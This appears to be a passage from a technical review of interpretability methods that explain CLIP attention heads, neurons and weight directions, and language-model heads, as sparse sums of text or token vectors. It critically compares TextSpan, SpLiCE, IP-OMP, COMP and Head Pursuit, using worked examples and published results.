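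The researchers' choice of sentences for the pool makes the clear lists look somewhat clearer. TextSpan can return five letters only if the pool contains at least five sentences about letters. If it had contained just one, the same head's list would have had one letter and four other descriptions, and we might not have recognised its role. But TextSpan still chose a sentence about a letter only when it explained more variance than thousands of other sentences, which didn't happen for most heads.

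The researchers also checked the descriptions against images. For the top description of a head, they retrieved the images whose head outputs had the largest dot products with it, and these matched the text. They repeated this for the top ten descriptions of three randomly chosen heads, and most matched. They also used single heads to search for similar images. Given the same starting image, a colour head returned images of black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned images with two objects. These checks support the labels, but they cover only the top-ranked images and rely on a person to judge the match.

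Basile and colleagues provide some independent support for the counting head's role. When they compared heads across 14 datasets, head 10 of layer 23 stood out on both MNIST and SVHN, two datasets of digit images. Head 1 of the same layer also stood out on both, but it stood out on random pixels too, so it is less specific to numbers.

Basile and colleagues also report new TextSpan results for some of the same heads, using the same pool of descriptions, which gives a rough idea of how stable the lists are. The letters head got the same five letters, with V and F swapped. For the location head in layer 21, three of the five places appear in both lists. For head 8 of layer 20, which Basile and colleagues label "Scenery", only "Vibrant urban energy" appears in both. The two groups may have used different images, and three heads is a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because if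 many descriptions have similar variance, a small change in the data can determine which one TextSpan picks.

Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations for unclear lists. The head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right descriptions, or several heads may have a coherent role only when we consider their outputs together. We can test the second explanation by extending the pool, and the third by running TextSpan on the sum of several heads' outputs. A list might also be unclear because the head has several roles at once, and the head's principal components give some evidence of whether it does.

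Someone has to assign the role names in the table's last column by reading the descriptions TextSpan picks for each head and deciding what they have in common. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automated this step by labelling five heads by hand and giving them to ChatGPT as examples for labelling the rest. It also compared six CLIP models and found lower entanglement scores for the two large ones (0.34 and 0.36) than for the four smaller ones (0.44 to 0.54), so the roles in ViT-L may be cleaner than those in smaller models. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) added a score for how consistently a head's descriptions fit its label. This score is useful because a language model asked for a common property will probably give one even when the descriptions are as unrelated as timekeeping and Andorra.

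### Removing the location heads

If a head represents location, removing its contribution should make the model less sensitive to location. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbird and landbird photographs placed on water or land backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They assigned roles to heads by hand from the TextSpan lists, then replaced the direct contributions of all the location heads with their averages. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

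The measure was the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handled worst:

| Model | Unmodified | Ten random heads averaged (best of five) | Location heads averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L, accuracy improved for birds on unusual backgrounds, as expected if the heads encode the background. It rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land. For birds on their usual backgrounds, it changed by at most one percentage point.

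This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible sentences, because the researchers used the lists to predict the effect of an intervention. But in ViT-L, the best of the five random trials improved by ten points, about 40% of the gain achieved using the heads' roles. In ViT-H, the gain was small, and accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. The experiment also tests only the broad label. If TextSpan had listed Peru instead of Cyprus, the researchers would have removed the same head and got the same result.

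### One principal component or several

Whether a head has one role or several is also the question behind the comparison that Basile and colleagues made between TextSpan's list for each late head and OMP's list for the head's first principal component. Both methods chose from Gandelsman and colleagues' pool, and the agreement score was

Z = |sim − μ| / σ

where sim is the cosine similarity between the two sets of descriptions, μ is the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole dictionary, and σ is the standard deviation.

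The letters head scored almost 5, and head 8 of layer 20, labelled "Scenery", scored low. Basile and colleagues conclude that the first component captures nearly all of some heads' roles, while other heads' roles seem to span several components.

A high score, such as five standard deviations, isn't quite as impressive as it sounds. Sentences that differ only in one letter probably have very similar text vectors, so any two lists of letters will score far above the dictionary's average. Two unusually dissimilar lists would also get a high score because the formula takes the absolute value, so we have to read the lists as well as the scores.

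OMP combines its five descriptions to rebuild one direction, while TextSpan removes a direction after each choice, so each new description has to account for variation that the earlier ones left. If TextSpan lists five letters for a head, then after four letter directions were removed, the head's outputs still varied more along a fifth letter than along any other description. So even the letters head, whose first component is enough to identify its role, varies along several directions related to letters, which is reasonable because a single direction can't separate many letters from one another.

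A head with one role may therefore need several components. Basile and colleagues repeated the comparison with OMP on the second principal component. For the location head in layer 21, this component still gave places: Hungary, Californian vineyards, a woodland refuge, the Australian rainforest and the Canadian Rockies. Head 0 of layer 22, whose TextSpan list consists of patterns such as houndstooth and quilted fabric, had the highest score, 3.73. The counting head scored 2.90. The letters head fell to 1.84, with the letters G and J followed by Monument Valley, a fantasy world and a labyrinth.

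If the lists for two components have different themes, the head may have several roles, and a single list for the whole head will mix them. In that case, it is better to run OMP on each of the first few components and report each list with its component's share of the variance. But different lists don't prove that the head has several roles, because PCA makes its components perpendicular and orders them by variance. If a head adds two features of similar strength, a component can be a mixture of both. The outputs of late heads also lie on curved surfaces, which single directions describe poorly. Head 8 of layer 20 scored only 0.35 on the second component, and we can't tell from these tests whether it has several roles or no role that matches the descriptions in this pool.

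A head's role can also depend on the position in the image encoder's input. All the results so far concern the class token, an extra position that CLIP adds to the image patches and uses for its final output. When Basile and colleagues applied OMP to the letters head's outputs at the image patches, the first component gave a natural landscape, futuristic technology, Egyptian pyramids, an irregular shape and italic text. Letters appeared only in the second component. The label "letters" therefore fits this head's output at the class token better than its output at the image patches.

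## Text explanations of single images, neurons and weights

TextSpan produces one list of descriptions for an attention head's contributions across thousands of images. Other researchers have used sparse sums of text vectors to explain smaller parts of CLIP's computation, such as one image's vector, one neuron, or one direction in a head's weights. Each of these is represented by a single vector, so the researchers use OMP or a related method instead of SOMP.

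### The gap between image and text vectors

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, explain the CLIP vector of one image as a sum of a few word vectors. SpLiCE first corrects for the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors. In MSCOCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption.

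If vectors of length 1 have an average similarity of 0.3, their mean has a length of about 0.55, the square root of 0.3. Image vectors therefore share a large common component, and text vectors share a different one. SpLiCE allows only positive coefficients, so each word it adds increases the text component, and no later word can reduce it.

The correction subtracts the mean image vector from the image's vector and the mean word vector from each word's vector, then rescales them all to length 1. After that, the average similarity is about zero among images, among words, and between images and words. To turn a finished sum of word vectors back into an ordinary CLIP vector, SpLiCE adds the image mean and rescales again. Without the correction, SpLiCE did worse on all three of Bhalla and colleagues' measures: classification accuracy, similarity to the original vector, and agreement with human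 captions.

The correction also makes the words describe how an image differs from the average MSCOCO photograph, so a property that most of those photographs share is unlikely to appear on any list. Two sets of vectors with the same average can still differ in every other way.

### SpLiCE's penalty compared with OMP

The dictionary contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400m, a large collection of web images. Bhalla and colleagues removed entries until no two had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped phrases that were nearly the average of their two words. Even after this pruning, a dictionary with a coherence of 0.9 guarantees recovery only for signals made of a single atom.

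For a centred image vector z, SpLiCE minimises

‖z − wD‖² + 2λ(w₁ + … + wₘ), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

This is the ℓ1 problem restricted to nonnegative coefficients. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning, and they found that even antonyms don't have opposite vectors in CLIP. Allowing negative coefficients improved the fit slightly but made the words agree less with human captions.

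With λ between 0.2 and 0.3, most images get 5 to 20 words. The ℓ1 penalty also distorts the coefficients. If two words have perpendicular vectors whose dot products with the image are 0.5 and 0.3, OMP gives them those coefficients. At λ = 0.25, the ℓ1 fit gives them 0.25 and 0.05, so the first word looks five times as important as the second. Rescaling the sum restores its length but not the original 5:3 ratio between the coefficients.

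The "ripe fruit" example shows how the choice of words differs. Let z be red + apple, rescaled to length 1:

| Method | red | apple | ripe fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, λ = 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| ℓ1, λ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| OMP, K = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| OMP, K = 2 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.97 |
| OMP, K = 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

As λ falls, the ℓ1 fit adds "red" and "apple" together and gradually reduces the weight on "ripe fruit", whereas OMP has to break a tie between "red" and "apple". But both words enter the ℓ1 fit only when λ falls below about 0.05. At the penalties SpLiCE normally uses, the ℓ1 fit returns the same wrong word as OMP, so convex optimisation does not prevent the error.

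Bhalla and colleagues ran a user study of SpLiCE that included a method based on greedy selection. Participants saw twenty ImageNet images with the six most important concepts from each method, and rated SpLiCE's concepts significantly higher for relevance to the image and for informativeness. The greedy method used a different dictionary and allowed negative coefficients, so we can't tell from the study whether SpLiCE's ℓ1 penalty caused the higher ratings.

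### Good accuracy with a poor fit

To test what the words retain, the researchers replaced each image's vector with its SpLiCE reconstruction and let CLIP classify the image.

| Dataset | Original CLIP vector | SpLiCE, 20 to 35 words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

ImageNet accuracy with 512 words per image was 55.2%, the same as with the original vectors, which have 512 dimensions. A list of 512 words is too long to explain an image to a reader, so the method should be judged on its shorter lists.

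The reconstructions were much less similar to the original vectors than one would expect from these accuracies. The word dictionary often gave no higher cosine similarity than a dictionary of random vectors. SpLiCE also adds the image mean at the end, so even a reconstruction with no words would have an average cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the images.

Bhalla and colleagues think that CLIP's vectors contain a lot of non-semantic information that words can't express. This may be true, but the accuracy test can't confirm it, because classification by class names ignores any error perpendicular to the class names' text vectors. The test shows that the words preserve the information needed for comparison with other words. Many ImageNet classes are animal species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe. Accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably when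 the researchers added the class names to the dictionary.

The lists are more convincing when we can check them against the images. SpLiCE summarises a dataset by decomposing each image separately and adding up the results, so a feature of only a few images doesn't have to compete for a place in a shared support, as it would in SOMP. In the "woman" class of CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. The researchers then looked through the class and found that at least 70 of its 600 images showed women who were in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. For monarch butterflies in ImageNet, "lilac flowers" was prominent, and nearly half of the validation images contained purple flowers.

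We can also edit the sum. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, setting the coefficients of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, but that of classifying gender only from 97% to 96%. This shows that the information about glasses in the reconstruction is largely in the words we would expect. The edit doesn't change CLIP, which still computes the same image vector.

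### Keeping the residual

The more recent *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses OMP in the opposite way, discarding the reconstruction and keeping the residual. It runs OMP on the text vector of a target concept, using a dictionary of distractors, which are other concepts that could be confused with the target. It then rescales the residual to length 1. The result is perpendicular to every distractor that OMP selected.

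Such a vector can no longer respond to the selected distractors, but it may retain little of the target. If the target is "ripe fruit" and the distractors are "red" and "apple", the residual has only 2% of the original's squared length. Rescaling the residual to length 1 makes it about seven times as long, whether or not it is related to ripeness.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit as a series of questions

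*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) classes SpLiCE as primarily a way to interpret images, because its coefficients aren't used to train a classifier. Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal (2023) do train a classifier on such coefficients in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*. They also interpret OMP as an approximation to information pursuit, an algorithm that works like the game of twenty questions. In each round, it selects the question whose answer is expected to be most informative about an unknown target, given the answers so far. The expected information depends on all the earlier answers, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially, as *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) points out.

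To connect the two algorithms, Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduce a random vector Z, whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The target to guess is the number x · Z, where x is the vector we want to explain, and the question for atom j asks for the number Dⱼ · Z. These two numbers are jointly Gaussian, and their correlation ρ is the cosine similarity between x and Dⱼ. The answer therefore provides

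−½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

bits of information about the target. The best first question is the atom with the largest absolute cosine similarity to x, which is also OMP's first choice.

The answers so far determine the part of x · Z that comes from the span of the atoms asked about, so only r · Z remains uncertain, where r is the residual. By the same reasoning, the best next question is the atom whose part outside that span, uⱼ, has the largest absolute cosine similarity with r. This is the rule of orthogonal least squares (OLS), and Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that their algorithm, IP-OMP, is the same as OLS.

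A question that halves the length of the residual gives one bit of information. For x = 2 car + red, asking about "car" reduces the squared length from 7.4 to 0.64, which gives about 1.8 bits. Stopping when the residual is small therefore means stopping when little uncertainty about x · Z remains.

But the information is about the vector x, not about the class of the image or what it shows. The order of the questions also depends only on x. In the ordinary game, the answer to "is it an animal?" determines what to ask next, whereas here a different Z would change every answer but not the questions. The derivation is a good reason to prefer the OLS rule if we want to describe x in few words, but it gives no reason to think that the network uses those words.

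In 1,000 simulations per setting with random dictionaries, OMP and IP-OMP recovered the true atoms almost equally often. Random atoms overlap little, though, so this is only weak evidence of how the two methods compare on dictionaries of words.

### A classifier that uses only the chosen words

Their classifier works in four steps:

1. Collect concepts for each class from GPT-3 and turn them into CLIP text vectors.
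2. Compute the CLIP vector of the image.
3. Run IP-OMP for K rounds to get K concepts and their coefficients.
4. Multiply each coefficient by a learned weight for each class and add up the results to get the class scores.

A class score is exactly a sum of K terms plus a constant, so we can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction. For a photograph of a tiger, the concepts with positive coefficients included "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal", while "salty flavor" and "witch" had negative ones. "A Savannah" had a positive coefficient although the photograph doesn't show a savannah. For an aircraft carrier, "originated in Sussex, England" had a large coefficient, but its weight in the classifier was very low.

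These examples show why an explanation can describe the classifier exactly without describing the image exactly. The linear layer can use any coefficient that helps to separate the classes, even one whose name makes no sense for the picture. For example, the coefficient named "witch" may be useful for recognising tigers.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared IP-OMP with an older method, variational information pursuit, which trains neural networks to choose the questions. They measured accuracy at different explanation lengths on five image datasets. IP-OMP had the better trade-off between accuracy and length on three datasets. The two methods were about equal on CIFAR-100, and variational information pursuit was better on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. IP-OMP needs no training to choose the concepts, but extracting 50 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images took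 about 40 hours on one graphics processor, and extracting 10 took about 6 hours. Training the networks for variational information pursuit took about four days.

### What one neuron does through later heads

At every position in the image, a neuron in one of CLIP's MLP layers adds a fixed output vector n to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the input. We could project n directly into the space that images and texts share and decompose it there, but the direct contributions of the MLP layers hardly affect CLIP's classifications.

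In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt instead follow what later attention heads do with the neuron's output. A later head takes n from an image patch, transforms it, and writes the result at the class token. Apart from normalisation, the neuron's second-order effect on an image is

Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ sᵢ n Wₕ P

where sᵢ is the neuron's strength at position i, aₕᵢ is the attention that head h pays to that position from the class token, Wₕ is the matrix with which the head transforms what it reads, and P is the projection into the shared space. The sum leaves out longer routes, such as those through a later MLP layer.

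Each image gives a different vector, but the researchers found that one direction per neuron approximates these vectors well. This is plausible because n, Wₕ and P are fixed, so the image can change only how much each head contributes. For each neuron, the effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images. They then decomposed each neuron's direction into a sparse set of text vectors, which often represented unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

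Images of ships and images of cars both have a positive dot product with a direction that lies between "ship" and "car", so a sparse sum of the two words doesn't show whether a neuron responds to either one or only to both together. The researchers tested such word lists by generating images that contained concepts a neuron associates with the wrong class, and these images misled CLIP. This is useful evidence for the lists, because they predicted mistakes that weren't used to fit them.

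### Singular vectors of a head's weights

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, explain attention heads without running the model on images. A head does two things: its attention pattern determines which positions it reads from, and its value-output matrix determines how it transforms what it reads. Their method, SITH, analyses only the value-output matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, so that for an input x the head computes

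x W = σ₁(x · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(x · u₂)v₂ + …

The head measures how much of uᵢ the input contains, multiplies that amount by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs vᵢ scaled by the result. In the version of CLIP studied, each head has 64 such pairs, so the 64 heads of the last four layers have 4,096. SITH projects each vᵢ into the shared space, applies SpLiCE's correction for the image–text gap, and looks for a few words whose vectors add up to it.

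The singular vectors differ from the principal components of the head's outputs. If the rows of Y are the inputs after attention has averaged them, the outputs are YW, and their second moments depend on WᵀYᵀYW. This has the same main directions as WᵀW only if the inputs are equally spread in every direction, which real inputs aren't. SITH therefore describes what a head could write, and a direction with a large singular value may rarely matter in practice. In return, the result doesn't depend on which images a researcher happened to choose. (Gentile and colleagues call SITH fully data-free, although the correction uses the mean of the image vectors in CC12M, a dataset of 12 million images.)

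The results are more detailed than TextSpan's. In a last-layer head that deals with colours, the strongest output direction was described by "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". Other directions in that head had lists describing purple, blue and orange.

However, these lists describe only one sign of each direction. Reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign returned by the decomposition software is arbitrary. If an input has a negative dot product with uᵢ, the head writes in the direction −vᵢ, which a list with only positive coefficients for vᵢ doesn't explain. A second list would be needed to describe −vᵢ.

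### Rewarding related words

SITH selects its words with COMP, which is short for Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit. It is the non-negative version of OMP with one addition to the score. According to the pseudocode in the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*, the score of a candidate atom j is

r · Dⱼ + β × (average of Dᵢ · Dⱼ over the atoms i already chosen)

where β, which the paper calls λ, sets the weight of the reward. In the first round there are no chosen atoms, so only the match with the vector counts. Each later round favours candidates that are similar to the words already on the list. With β = 0, COMP is ordinary non-negative OMP.

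The reward can outweigh how much a word explains. Suppose the singular vector has length 1 and COMP has chosen "car". "Automobile" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "car" but explains none of the residual, so its score is 0.29 at β = 0.3, the value used for most of the published lists. A word unrelated to "car" gets no reward, so COMP chooses it only if its dot product with the residual is above 0.29. COMP will therefore choose a synonym that adds nothing over an unrelated feature that accounts for less than about 8% of the squared length. At β = 0.4, this limit rises to about 15%. The residual shrinks as the list grows but the reward doesn't, which makes it harder to add a new theme in later rounds.

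In this example, the refit gives "automobile" a coefficient of zero, so the word takes up a round but doesn't appear in the final sum. That would explain why some published lists have fewer than the five words the setting allows. One list, for bridesmaids, has only "junior bridesmaids" and "pretty dress".

Gentile and colleagues compared COMP with non-negative OMP and with top-K similarity, using lists of 5 to 50 concepts from ConceptNet, a collection of more than 1.3 million phrases. They measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between a singular vector and its reconstruction. To measure interpretability, they had the language model GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how clearly the words on a list pointed to a single theme.

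| Method | Coherence of the words | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K similarity | high | poor, and hardly better with more words |
| Non-negative OMP | low, even with five words | best |
| COMP | between the two | between the two |

The pattern was the same in all four layers. None of the methods reconstructed every singular vector well, even with 50 concepts. Still, replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their COMP reconstructions had almost no effect on classification accuracy. As with SpLiCE, this test is not very sensitive to errors that text can't express.

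### Editing the model

The most direct test of the lists was on Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of birds on usual and unusual backgrounds. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly the five-word list for each of the 4,096 output directions referred to a background or location. Gentile and colleagues then zeroed the singular value of every direction rated at least 3 out of 5. Worst-group accuracy is again the accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

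| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| The same number of random singular values set to zero (average of five runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads selected with TextSpan set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions selected with SITH set to zero | 82.7% | 70.6% |

SITH's edits gained 22.7 points over the unedited model, while random edits caused a loss, which is strong evidence that SITH's lists identify directions related to backgrounds. The advantage over TextSpan is less certain, because Gandelsman and colleagues' original experiment reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.9%, higher than SITH's result, by replacing the location heads with their averages instead of zeros. The two set-ups differ slightly, so the results are not exactly comparable, but how a head is removed may matter as much as SITH's finer selection.

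The table also doesn't show whether COMP was necessary, because it has no row for directions selected from the lists of non-negative OMP or top-K similarity. Selecting single directions instead of whole heads might produce the gain with any of the three methods.

Gains on other tasks were much smaller. By strengthening directions related to a task's class names and weakening others, Gentile and colleagues raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft, and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. They also tried to make CLIP retrieve safe content in response to unsafe queries. The success rate over the top ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. A model trained for this purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%. So even when a list names a direction correctly, adjusting that direction may give us little control over what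 the model does.

They also applied COMP to the change in a head's weights after fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned CLIP on flower species, the directions of the original heads moved very little, but the strongest directions of the change had descriptions such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". The words don't have to be exact for this use, which only involves checking whether their theme matches the training data.

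### Whether coherent explanations are truer

COMP's reward depends on the dictionary and the words already chosen, not on the singular vector, so it provides no evidence about what the vector represents. It can, however, act as a prior belief that a direction has one theme, which can make an explanation more accurate if that belief is usually true.

A prior is somewhat justified because, with a dictionary as large as ConceptNet, a greedy algorithm will always find something that matches the residual. Even if the residual were noise in 768 dimensions, the best of 1.35 million unrelated atoms would have a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with it. Some of the odd words in non-negative OMP's lists are probably matches of this kind, and replacing them with words related to the first word would remove errors.

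A vector sometimes contains a second, weaker theme. COMP may leave it out, which makes the list look more certain than it should. This is less likely when the two themes are equally strong. For a direction halfway between "ship" and "car", the second word has a dot product of about 0.7 with the residual, well above that of a synonym of the first. A wrong first word is a bigger problem, because every later round favors words that resemble it.

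Texts with different meanings can also have similar vectors. One list for yellow in the colour head contains "yellow press" and "yellow fever" alongside "yellow clothes". The shared word makes the theme obvious, and the theme seems to be right here, but a newspaper style and a disease don't add independent support for it.

The published comparison can't show whether COMP's word lists are more accurate than those from non-negative OMP, because GPT-5-mini's ratings measure the same property that COMP rewards. Non-negative OMP did better on the only measure that involves the vector itself. I would treat COMP's lists as easier to read but not more accurate, and print the lists from non-negative OMP next to them so that readers can see which words the reward removed. A fairer test would build vectors from two unrelated concepts in known proportions and count how often each method finds both.

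## Finding specialised heads in language models

In *Head Pursuit* (NeurIPS 2025), Basile and colleagues run SOMP on the attention heads of language models, using the unembedding matrix as the dictionary instead of CLIP's text vectors. They also start from a concept, such as colours, and look for the heads that deal with it. They then test those heads by changing what each one adds to the residual stream.

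### The logit lens and one step of matching pursuit

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a language model's last step to a vector from the middle of the model. It computes the vector's dot product with every row of the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores, or logits. We can also apply it to the output of a single head.

The logit lens and one step of matching pursuit on one example compute the same dot products, but the logit lens ranks tokens by signed value, while matching pursuit picks the token with the largest absolute value. Suppose a head output has a dot product of −3 with "winter", 2 with "July" and 1.9 with "June", and that all rows have length 1. The logit lens lists "July" and then "June", with "winter" at the bottom. Matching pursuit picks "winter" and gives it the coefficient −3. Basile and colleagues describe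 the two methods as equivalent, but the methods agree on the top token only when the dot product with the largest absolute value is positive.

The signed ranking is better for predicting which words a head makes more likely, but SOMP uses the absolute ranking, which is better for reconstructing the head's output. A SOMP list can therefore include a token whose score the head lowers. The published lists give no coefficients, so they don't show whether the months head in Mistral-7B mostly raises or lowers the score of "December".

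One step of matching pursuit also selects only one atom. A logit-lens list of five tokens corresponds to picking the top K tokens by signed similarity, because the logit lens doesn't subtract each token's contribution before picking the next.

The lengths of the rows also matter, because matching pursuit needs rows of length 1, while the logit lens uses them as they are. The formulas and pseudocode in *Head Pursuit* contain no rescaling step, so anyone reproducing the lists should check whether the released code rescales the rows. The logit lens may also apply the model's final normalisation, which can multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. In that case, the dot products match only if the dictionary includes the same weights.

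The comparison is still useful because it shows that SOMP, unlike the logit lens, pools many examples and removes what the tokens already selected explain. Neither method needs training. The Attention Lens, an earlier extension of the logit lens to single heads, trains a separate probe for each head, which Basile and colleagues think requires too much compute for models with billions of parameters.

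### Two sets of lists for four heads

The logit lens gives a separate list of tokens for each example. To get one list per head, Basile and colleagues took the five highest-scoring tokens for each TriviaQA question and reported the five that occurred most often across questions. The labels in the table are theirs.

| Head in Mistral-7B | SOMP | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 25, head 14 ("Months") | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
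| Layer 24, head 20 ("Nationality") | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 30, head 28 ("Numbers") | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |
| Layer 18, head 27 ("Politics") | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |

(The repeated entries are presumably different tokens that look the same in print, such as a word with and without a space before it.)

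For the months head, the two lists share only "October" and "February". The logit lens uses two of its five places for "Oct" and "October", whereas SOMP subtracts "October" before it continues, which should lower the score of "Oct". Basile and colleagues describe the logit-lens lists as noisier and highly redundant. But "Sunday" and "breakfast" also relate to time, so they may not be noise. If the head deals with dates and times in general, SOMP's five months give a tidier but narrower description.

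The nationality head shows the problem with near-synonyms most clearly. From the logit-lens list, we would conclude that the head is about the United States, while SOMP's list suggests nationalities in general. It is harder to say which list is better for the politics head. Four of the five logit-lens tokens are about the pandemic, and SOMP also puts "COVID" first, so the label "Politics" is based on the four words after it in SOMP's list.

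Besides removing what earlier tokens explain, SOMP ignores signs and adds up scores over all questions, while the logit-lens list counts how often a token reaches the top five. A better comparison would use the five tokens with the highest scores in SOMP's first round, because that list would differ from SOMP's only in the removal step. The researchers also picked the four heads as examples from 1,024, so these results don't show how many of the other heads' lists are this clear.

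### Ranking heads for a concept

To find the heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues start with words:

1. Collect words for the concept from a hand-made list, the class names of a dataset, or another language model.
2. Keep only the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to those words.
3. Run SOMP on each head's outputs with this small dictionary, typically for 50 rounds.
4. Rank the heads by explained variance and take the top k.

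If the dictionary has fewer than 50 atoms, SOMP selects all of them, so greedy selection has no effect on the ranking of heads. For the ten digits, the score is then the share of the head's output that lies in the span of the digit tokens. The pooling rule and the lengths of the rows make no difference, because they affect only the order in which SOMP picks atoms. Near-synonyms also matter little, since swapping "car" for "automobile" hardly changes the span. The ranking therefore avoids many of the problems that make individual words on a SOMP list hard to trust.

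Explained variance also ignores sign. A head that lowers the scores of colour words can rank as high as one that raises them, and earlier work has found heads that suppress words, for example to avoid repetition. Because the score is a share of each head's own variance, a head that adds a tiny vector can outrank one that adds a large vector.

For comparison, Basile and colleagues ranked heads with the logit lens by the average logit of the concept's tokens. Because dot products are linear, averaging them over all examples and tokens gives the same number as a single dot product:

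average logit = x̄ · D̄

where x̄ is the head's average output and D̄ is the average of the concept's rows (apart from any normalisation of individual examples). This score can miss a head that tells members of the concept apart. Take two perpendicular atoms of length 1, "France" and "Germany", and a third, "the", perpendicular to both:

| | Output on question 1 | Output on question 2 | Average country logit | Share in the span of the countries |
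|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | France − Germany | Germany − France | 0 | 100% |
| Head B | 0.5 France + 0.5 Germany + 3 the | the same | 0.5 | 5% |

Head A helps determine which country the model names, while head B slightly raises the logits of both countries on every question. The logit-lens ranking puts B first and the SOMP ranking puts A first. So if the heads SOMP selects do better in an experiment, this may be because squaring stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, rather than because SOMP selects atoms one at a time. Ranking heads by the average squared logit would help separate these explanations.

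### What flipping a head tests

In most of their experiments, Basile and colleagues flip the selected heads by multiplying their outputs by −1. This is a stronger change than removal. Suppose the rest of the model gives "red" a score of 3 and a head adds 2. Removing the head lowers the score from 5 to 3, and flipping it lowers the score to 1.

That covers only the direct effect. Every later layer also receives the changed residual stream, as Basile and colleagues point out. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so six layers come after the months head and thirteen after the politics head. If flipping a set of heads reduces the number of correct country answers, those answers depend on the heads directly or indirectly, but the heads may not write country names themselves. They might instead pass on the information that the question is about geography, which later layers need to find the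 answer. One way to separate these possibilities would be to flip the heads' terms only in the final sum and leave the inputs of all later layers unchanged.

A flipped output may also be a vector the head never normally produces, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the head's role. Flipping random heads gives some idea of how much damage this causes. For each experiment, Basile and colleagues drew ten random sets that excluded the selected heads but had the same number of heads in each layer, and they report the median. Matching the layers is important because flipping an early head affects more of the model. But the sets aren't matched for output size, and flipping a larger vector changes the residual stream more.

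### Country names and toxic text

Country names make up just over 6% of the answers in TriviaQA's test set. Basile and colleagues selected heads for country names using the training questions and then flipped them on the test questions. Flipping 8 or more heads (8 is 0.8% of the total) noticeably reduced performance on questions with country names as answers, while performance on the other questions declined more gradually. Some decline on the other questions is expected, because a question can involve a country without having one as its answer.

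Flipping the heads from the logit-lens ranking did equal damage to both groups of questions. We would expect this if that ranking favours heads like B in the example, which add much the same vector to every question. Flipping random heads had no significant effect, according to the paper. Maiorca, one of the paper's authors, is more cautious in his thesis. He calls the effect "limited" and says it suggests, rather than confirms, that the selected heads are specific to countries.

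Toxic language is a harder test because no complete list of toxic words exists. Basile and colleagues used two sets of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), taken from the web, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), written for this purpose. They built the dictionary from toxic words that another language model, Llama 3.1, extracted from Mistral-7B's responses. The table shows how many responses a toxicity classifier flagged after the intervention, relative to the unmodified model.

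| Prompts | Heads flipped | SOMP | Logit lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| RTP | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RTP | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RTP | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |

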